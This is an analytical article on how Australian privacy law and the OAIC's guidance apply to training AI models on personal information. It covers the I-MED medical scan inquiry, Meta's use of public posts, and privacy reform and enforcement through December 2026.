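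The government's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) would make the position clearer. Consent would have to be "unambiguous", which would make it harder to infer from silence. An organisation would not need consent for every new use, but it would have to show that the use was fair and reasonable, considering factors such as what a reasonable person would expect and whether the individual had a "genuine choice". An opt-out could be evidence of that choice even if it did not amount to consent. The bill would also remove the separate requirement that a new use be related to the primary purpose. It would generally require consent before an organisation disclosed personal information for money, which would affect companies that sell user data to AI developers.

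### What APP 10 requires

Even when an organisation is permitted to use personal information, APP 10 requires it to take reasonable steps to keep that information accurate, up to date and complete. This duty applies both when the organisation collects the information and when it uses or discloses it. On use or disclosure, the organisation must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is relevant to the purpose.

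The OAIC's *Chapter 10 APP 10 Quality of personal information* (2019) defines information as inaccurate if it contains an error or is misleading, but an opinion is not inaccurate merely because the person it describes disagrees with it. Information is out of date if it is no longer current, and incomplete if it gives a partial or misleading picture. For example, a tenancy database may correctly record that a tenant owed a debt but omit that the tenant has since paid it.

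Quality therefore depends on the purpose. A 2015 article saying that police had charged a named woman may be an accurate record of that day's news. If a court later cleared her, a model that learned only from the article could give a seriously misleading account of her. Lawyerly's *Public court lists not 'free for all', tribunal says* reports a similar failure that did not involve AI. A tribunal found that a company that scraped court databases had broken privacy law by not removing a litigant's name after the charges against her were dropped.

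The OAIC advises organisations to reassess the quality of information before using it for a new purpose. For example, a customer's address from 2017 may have been correct when the bank answered the query, but it may now be out of date and is almost certainly irrelevant to teaching a chatbot how to explain a mortgage. Removing it would help the bank comply with APP 10 as well as APP 6.

APP 10 concerns personal information, not the general quality of a model. The guidance sometimes obscures this by calling for reasonable steps to ensure accuracy "in generative AI models". A chatbot's wrong answer about the boiling point of ethanol does not put its operator in breach of the Privacy Act, but a false statement that a named dentist has lost their licence may, if the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent such errors.

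### How much accuracy the intended use demands

Whether a step is reasonable depends on the sensitivity of the information, the nature of the organisation, the possible harm and how practicable the step is. The OAIC does not accept inconvenience or cost as an excuse unless the burden is excessive in the circumstances. It says a generative model's intended purpose will be especially important, and contrasts a system that writes songs with one that summarises insurance claims for assessors.

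A song generator may invent a detail about a real singer, but users do not normally rely on lyrics for facts. Its developer might reasonably test for defamatory or intrusive lyrics, explain that the words are fictional and provide a way to report problems. An insurance summary, however, can influence whether someone receives money. If the model summarising a claim changes "no previous back injury" to "previous back injury", an assessor who reads only the summary may reject a valid claim. The developer would need to test the model on many kinds of claims, measure omissions as well as false statements, and preferably link each point to the original document so the assessor can check it.

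The OAIC accepts that complete accuracy may be unnecessary if the developer intends the output as a probabilistic guess and makes this clear. This would not help the insurance developer much, because a summary that assessors use to decide claims has the same effect even if it is labelled a guess.

### What the suggested safeguards can do

The OAIC suggests disclaimers, output filters, testing before release and a process for updating the model. A disclaimer can state when the training data ends or that users should not rely on the model for important decisions. It does not correct a false statement, and the person the statement is about may never see the statement or the disclaimer.

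Testing can show how often a model makes particular kinds of errors and whether they affect some groups more than others, but it cannot cover every person a user might ask about. A model that tests well on politicians and athletes may still make errors about an accountant whose name appears on three web pages.

Updating helps once someone has found an error, but the developer needs a way to hear about the error and a technical means of correcting it. Giving the model access to a current database is often easier than changing what it learned in training, though its output can still misstate what the database contains. An output filter can block a telephone number or a known false claim, but it leaves the model unchanged. It may also miss the same claim in different words or block true statements about another person with the same name.

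These limits also affect the chatbot provider in the OAIC's second example, which plans to retrain its model on the model's responses as well as users' prompts. Elsewhere in the guidance, the OAIC warns that errors can accumulate when developers train successive models on earlier models' output. If the provider does not remove false statements about people from the responses, it may train the next version to repeat them.

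### Factual errors and unlearning since 2024

The OAIC based its guidance on the technology of 2024, and some details are now out of date. The OAIC says that without protective measures, a language model asked how many times the letter "b" appears in "banana" will generally answer two or three, when the correct answer is one. It attributes the error to the many questions about the letters "a" and "n" in training data, and to models processing text in chunks rather than letters. Newer models that reason step by step can spell out the word and count correctly.

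Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can produce false statements even if its training data contains no errors, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model straight after its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also argue that common tests encourage guessing by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty. Cleaning the dataset, the first of the OAIC's suggested steps on accuracy, therefore cannot prevent all false statements about private individuals. Training a model to say when it does not know would help more.

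Otorepec described unlearning in 2024 as not yet robust, and it remained difficult afterwards. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a few steps of further training could reverse existing methods' effects. They got better results by training a new model to imitate the one that had undergone unlearning. In some tests this was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but it still took 60–80% as much computing power. Their experiments concerned the removal of skills and hazardous knowledge, not individual people's details.

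A developer could hardly repeat such a process every time someone asked for a correction or withdrew consent. More realistically, it can correct or delete the record in the dataset, filter the current model's output and leave the information out of the next full training run. To do that, it needs to know which source each record came from, and it has to start tracking this before training begins.

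## How the regulator applied the guidance and how others received it

The OAIC appears not to have ruled against any company for training an AI model on personal information. It came closest in an inquiry into medical scans, which ended in the company's favour.

### The I-MED inquiry

I-MED Radiology Network is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging company, with 250 clinics and more than six million procedures a year. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it gave Annalise.ai, then its joint venture with the health AI company Harrison.ai, fewer than 30 million patient studies and a similar number of diagnostic reports. Each study is one patient's complete imaging session and may contain several images. Annalise.ai used the material to train a model that helps radiologists read scans. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

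The OAIC learned of this from media reports on 19 September 2024 and began asking questions the next day, a month before it published the guidance. I-MED argued that it had not needed consent because the data was no longer personal information by the time Annalise.ai received it. The result therefore depended on how well I-MED had de-identified the data. Before sharing it, the company had:

- separated the data from its underlying patient records
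- scanned the records with text recognition software
- hashed patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers, which means replacing each with a string of characters calculated from it
- moved dates to random ones within a set number of years
- grouped some fields into large cohorts so that unusual patients did not stand out
- redacted text within an image or within 10% of its boundary.

I-MED's contract prohibited Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. It also required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. These terms mattered because the same files might have been personal information if published on a public website, where anyone could compare them with other records.

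The process sometimes failed, and Annalise.ai found and reported what the OAIC calls a "very small number" of instances in which it had received personal information. The companies then deleted or de-identified the material. OAIC staff examined samples of the scans and other data and found no identifiable personal information.

In July 2025 the OAIC announced that Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind had closed the inquiry. Kind accepted that I-MED had not entirely removed the risk of re-identification, but considered the risk low enough that the data was no longer personal information. The OAIC published the case as an example of good practice and noted that I-MED's methods reflected many of those endorsed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

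The OAIC made only preliminary inquiries to decide whether to open a full investigation. Kind noted that the OAIC had not compelled the companies to produce documents. The companies themselves supplied the samples. The OAIC said that it could still investigate I-MED and was not endorsing the company's practices.

### What the I-MED result leaves unexplained

The OAIC did not say what legal basis I-MED had for de-identifying the records. They were health information before they were de-identified, and the guidance treats de-identification as a secondary use. Without consent, I-MED needed an exception under APP 6. The most likely one was the reasonable expectations test, because the OAIC generally regards de-identification as directly related to the original purpose.

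That view is harder to accept when a clinic removes names from old files to supply training data to another company than when it does so to protect its patients. A patient who had a knee scanned in 2020 may not have expected the scan to be used that way. If the OAIC considers only the act of de-identification, any organisation that does it well can reuse its records for almost anything. If the OAIC also considers the reason for it, I-MED would have had to show that patients expected their scans to help train a commercial product. The decision to close the inquiry fits the first approach, but the OAIC gave no argument for that approach.

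The public account also has technical gaps. Hashing is a weak protection if someone can guess the original value. Australian mobile numbers begin with 04, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but the OAIC does not say whether I-MED used one. The diagnostic reports are written in prose, so a report that mentions a particular road accident could identify the patient without containing a name or number.

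Researchers had raised similar concerns about health data well before the inquiry. In 2016 the Australian Department of Health published supposedly de-identified medical billing records for about a tenth of the population. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne later showed that someone who knew a few facts about a patient, such as the year of birth and the dates of some procedures, could find that patient's record. The risk was lower for I-MED's data because I-MED gave it to one company under contract, whereas anyone could download the billing records.

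In a 2019 experiment at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues reconstructed faces from the head MRI scans of 84 volunteers, and facial recognition software matched 70 of them to the right photograph. A CT scan of the head can also show the shape of the face. I-MED shared CT scans, and the OAIC's list of I-MED's precautions does not mention altering facial features.

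Better de-identification would not answer the ethical objection that patients went to I-MED for a diagnosis and could not refuse when the company put their scans to commercial use. In I-MED's defence, the model may help future patients, and letting patients refuse could have made it less accurate for groups whose members refused more often. But I-MED could have announced the project in its clinics and let patients opt out before it shared any data. The Privacy Act did not require this once the data was de-identified.

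### Responses from lawyers and industry

Most published commentary on the guidance came from law firms, which mainly explained to clients how to comply. They generally accepted the OAIC's interpretation, and their reservations were practical, such as MinterEllison's doubts about obtaining consent for historical data. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, focused more on how the guidance fitted Australia's wider AI policy. Large technology companies seem to have focused mainly on the broader debate about the Privacy Act, where they could argue for different rules.

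Meta had the most obvious interest in the guidance. On 11 September 2024 its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, appeared before the Senate inquiry into AI. She at first rejected a suggestion that Meta had trained its models on Australians' posts from as far back as 2007. Senator David Shoebridge then asked whether Meta had taken the text and photos of every public Facebook and Instagram post since that year, and she agreed that it had. She said that Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18, but accepted that it could use photos of children on their parents' public accounts. European users could object to the training, but Australians had no such option.

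Less than six weeks later, the regulator published its guidance, which includes an example close to these facts, in which a social media company trains on old posts. The company in the example licenses its model to others, while Meta also uses its models for an assistant inside its own apps. This may connect Meta's training more closely to the service people signed up for. Meta would still have to show that someone posting holiday photos in 2007 would reasonably have expected this use, which seems very difficult.

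In June 2025 Meta defended the use of such material in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Harnessing data and digital technology inquiry* (2025). It argued that generative models need large and varied collections of real data to avoid bias and use language accurately. Legislation, for example, contains little personal information, but Meta said it does not show how people discuss culture, art or new trends. Meta said that conversations on its services teach a model how Australians talk about local ideas and public figures. It rejected synthetic data as an alternative, arguing that a model has to learn from real data before it can generate synthetic data.

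This is a reasonable argument that some developers must train on real conversations. It does not show that Meta needs every public post or cannot ask the people who wrote them, and it would not satisfy APP 6.

Meta complained in its submission that recent developments were making Australian privacy law "out of step with international norms" and discouraging investment in AI, but it did not name the October 2024 guidance. It asked the government to keep the Act's flexible approach and the broad principles on which the OAIC had based its guidance, but to make innovation and economic interests explicit objectives of the Act and require the Privacy Commissioner to consider them. Meta also opposed changing the definition of personal information, and suggested that the OAIC could resolve any remaining uncertainty by issuing more guidance.

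### The regulator's reply

Technology companies had told the Productivity Commission that strict enforcement of privacy law could prevent them from developing AI tools that raise productivity. Kind responded on the day the OAIC published the I-MED report, a few days before the commission was due to release its interim findings. She said AI would not deliver productivity gains unless the public trusted it, and cited two surveys. In the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's digital platforms consumer survey, 83% of respondents agreed that companies should seek consent before using people's data to train AI models. In the OAIC's Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey, 84% wanted more control and choice over the collection and use of their information.

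The surveys show what people want, but they do not establish that stronger privacy rules would increase the use of AI, since many people use services whose data practices they dislike. The 83% figure is more useful as evidence for applying the reasonable expectations test. A company will find it harder to argue that its users expected training without consent when most people think it should have asked. However, a cynical user may well expect a company to train on personal information without consent, even while believing that it should ask.

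Kind also cited I-MED as an example of how to develop AI within the law. I-MED did not ask its patients for consent either. De-identification made consent legally unnecessary, but many of the people who said in the first survey that companies should ask first would probably still have wanted I-MED to ask.

### What privacy advocates wanted

Few privacy advocates seem to have addressed the guidance directly. They had less reason to, because it mostly supports their view of the existing law, which they were campaigning to change. Digital Rights Watch, a charity that campaigns on online freedoms, and the consumer organisation CHOICE have called for the law to require companies to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. The Australian Privacy Foundation, a volunteer group, has long objected to the exemption for small businesses.

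The argument for a fairness requirement is that notices and consent forms rely too much on individuals to protect themselves. Few people can work out from a privacy policy what a model might learn about them, and someone who needs a bank account or a medical scan cannot realistically negotiate. On this view, the duty should fall on the company, which knows what it plans to do with the data. The main objection is that "fair and reasonable" is vague, so a developer could spend a great deal on a model before learning that a regulator considers its training data unfair.

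Advocates have also influenced the law through individual cases and research. A 2022 CHOICE investigation into facial recognition in shops led the OAIC to investigate Bunnings. That case led to the tribunal decision that the OAIC's 2026 chapter on collection relies on. Katharine Kemp, a privacy law academic at the University of New South Wales, wrote the paper on direct collection that the guidance cites.

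### The Productivity Commission's alternative

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, published its interim report in August 2025. It proposed letting organisations comply with the Privacy Act either by following the existing rules or by meeting criteria based on the outcomes they achieved for people's privacy. The commission also advised against a right to erasure, saying it would cost businesses a lot and have uncertain benefits.

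An outcomes test could have helped AI developers considerably. A developer might have argued that its filters and security protected people from harm, instead of showing that those people expected their information to be used for training. This would have brought Australia closer to the European legitimate interests basis.

The OAIC objected to the second route, and although supporters could fairly say that consent forms and privacy notices are expensive to produce and that few people read them, there are good reasons to doubt that the route would work for AI training. Companies would choose whichever route demanded less of them. The regulator might also have to prove that an outcome was bad, which is difficult when a chatbot tells a stranger something false about a person who never sees the statement.

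The commission completed its final report in December 2025. The government's draft bill, published eight months later, is the clearest indication of its position. The bill includes the fair and reasonable test, as well as the right to erasure that the interim report had opposed.

### Law reform up to December 2026

Parliament has passed one set of privacy reforms since the guidance appeared. Ford writes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that the 2024 amendments gave the OAIC new enforcement powers, authorised a children's online privacy code, required more openness about automated decisions and let individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy. A person could try to sue an AI developer under the new right, but would have to prove that the invasion was serious and that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. Being included in a web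 crawl with millions of other people would rarely be enough to meet that test.

HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says the duty to disclose automated decisions, which begins on 10 December 2026, can apply to ordinary software as well as AI, and even when a person makes the final decision. The duty covers decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or interests, not the training of models. A bank that uses a model to help assess loans may have to disclose this in its privacy policy, but the duty does not require it to explain whose records trained the model.

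The second set of reforms was still a draft in early December 2026, and there was no report that the government had introduced it to Parliament. The Attorney-General's Department describes a package of roughly 40 proposals, 25 of which come from an earlier review of the Act and would strengthen privacy protections. Ford expects the fair and reasonable test to matter most for organisations that use AI, advanced analytics or large-scale data processing. They would have to show that their handling of personal information was objectively fair, and could not rely on consent and long privacy notices alone.

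The right to erasure would let people ask large digital platforms, such as social media and search companies, to destroy their personal information. *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold for these platforms as $500 million. Under this right, a platform might have to delete a user's posts from its training data. The Attorney-General's Department did not mention models already trained on such posts when it announced the bill.

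The bill would not necessarily have changed the I-MED result. The fairness test would apply to personal information, so a company could still avoid the test by de-identifying its records well enough. Patients who object to the commercial use of their de-identified scans would need a different reform.

### Enforcement since the guidance

On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices. They do not concern AI training. *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling* (Crotty, 2026) links them to a review of 60 organisations that began in January and covered the rental and property sector, among others. The OAIC examined how these organisations explained their in-person collection of personal information. One real estate agent's privacy policy mentioned conversations with its representatives, but did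 not say that the agent collected personal information at open houses or why.

The OAIC could use the same powers against an AI developer with a similarly vague policy. According to IAPP's *OAIC's privacy sweep highlights new enforcement powers, in-person data collection concerns*, the OAIC can issue infringement notices for certain technical breaches, including deficient privacy notices. A company that trains a model on customers' messages but says only that it uses their data to "improve services" could risk an infringement notice. These notices are less suitable for deciding whether customers would reasonably have expected the training, because that depends on disputed facts and judgement.

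The OAIC would probably have to settle such a question through a full investigation, which can take years. iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy* reports the result of one long case, about the White Pages telephone directory. If an investigation into AI training took as long, the developer could replace the model several times before the OAIC reached a decision.
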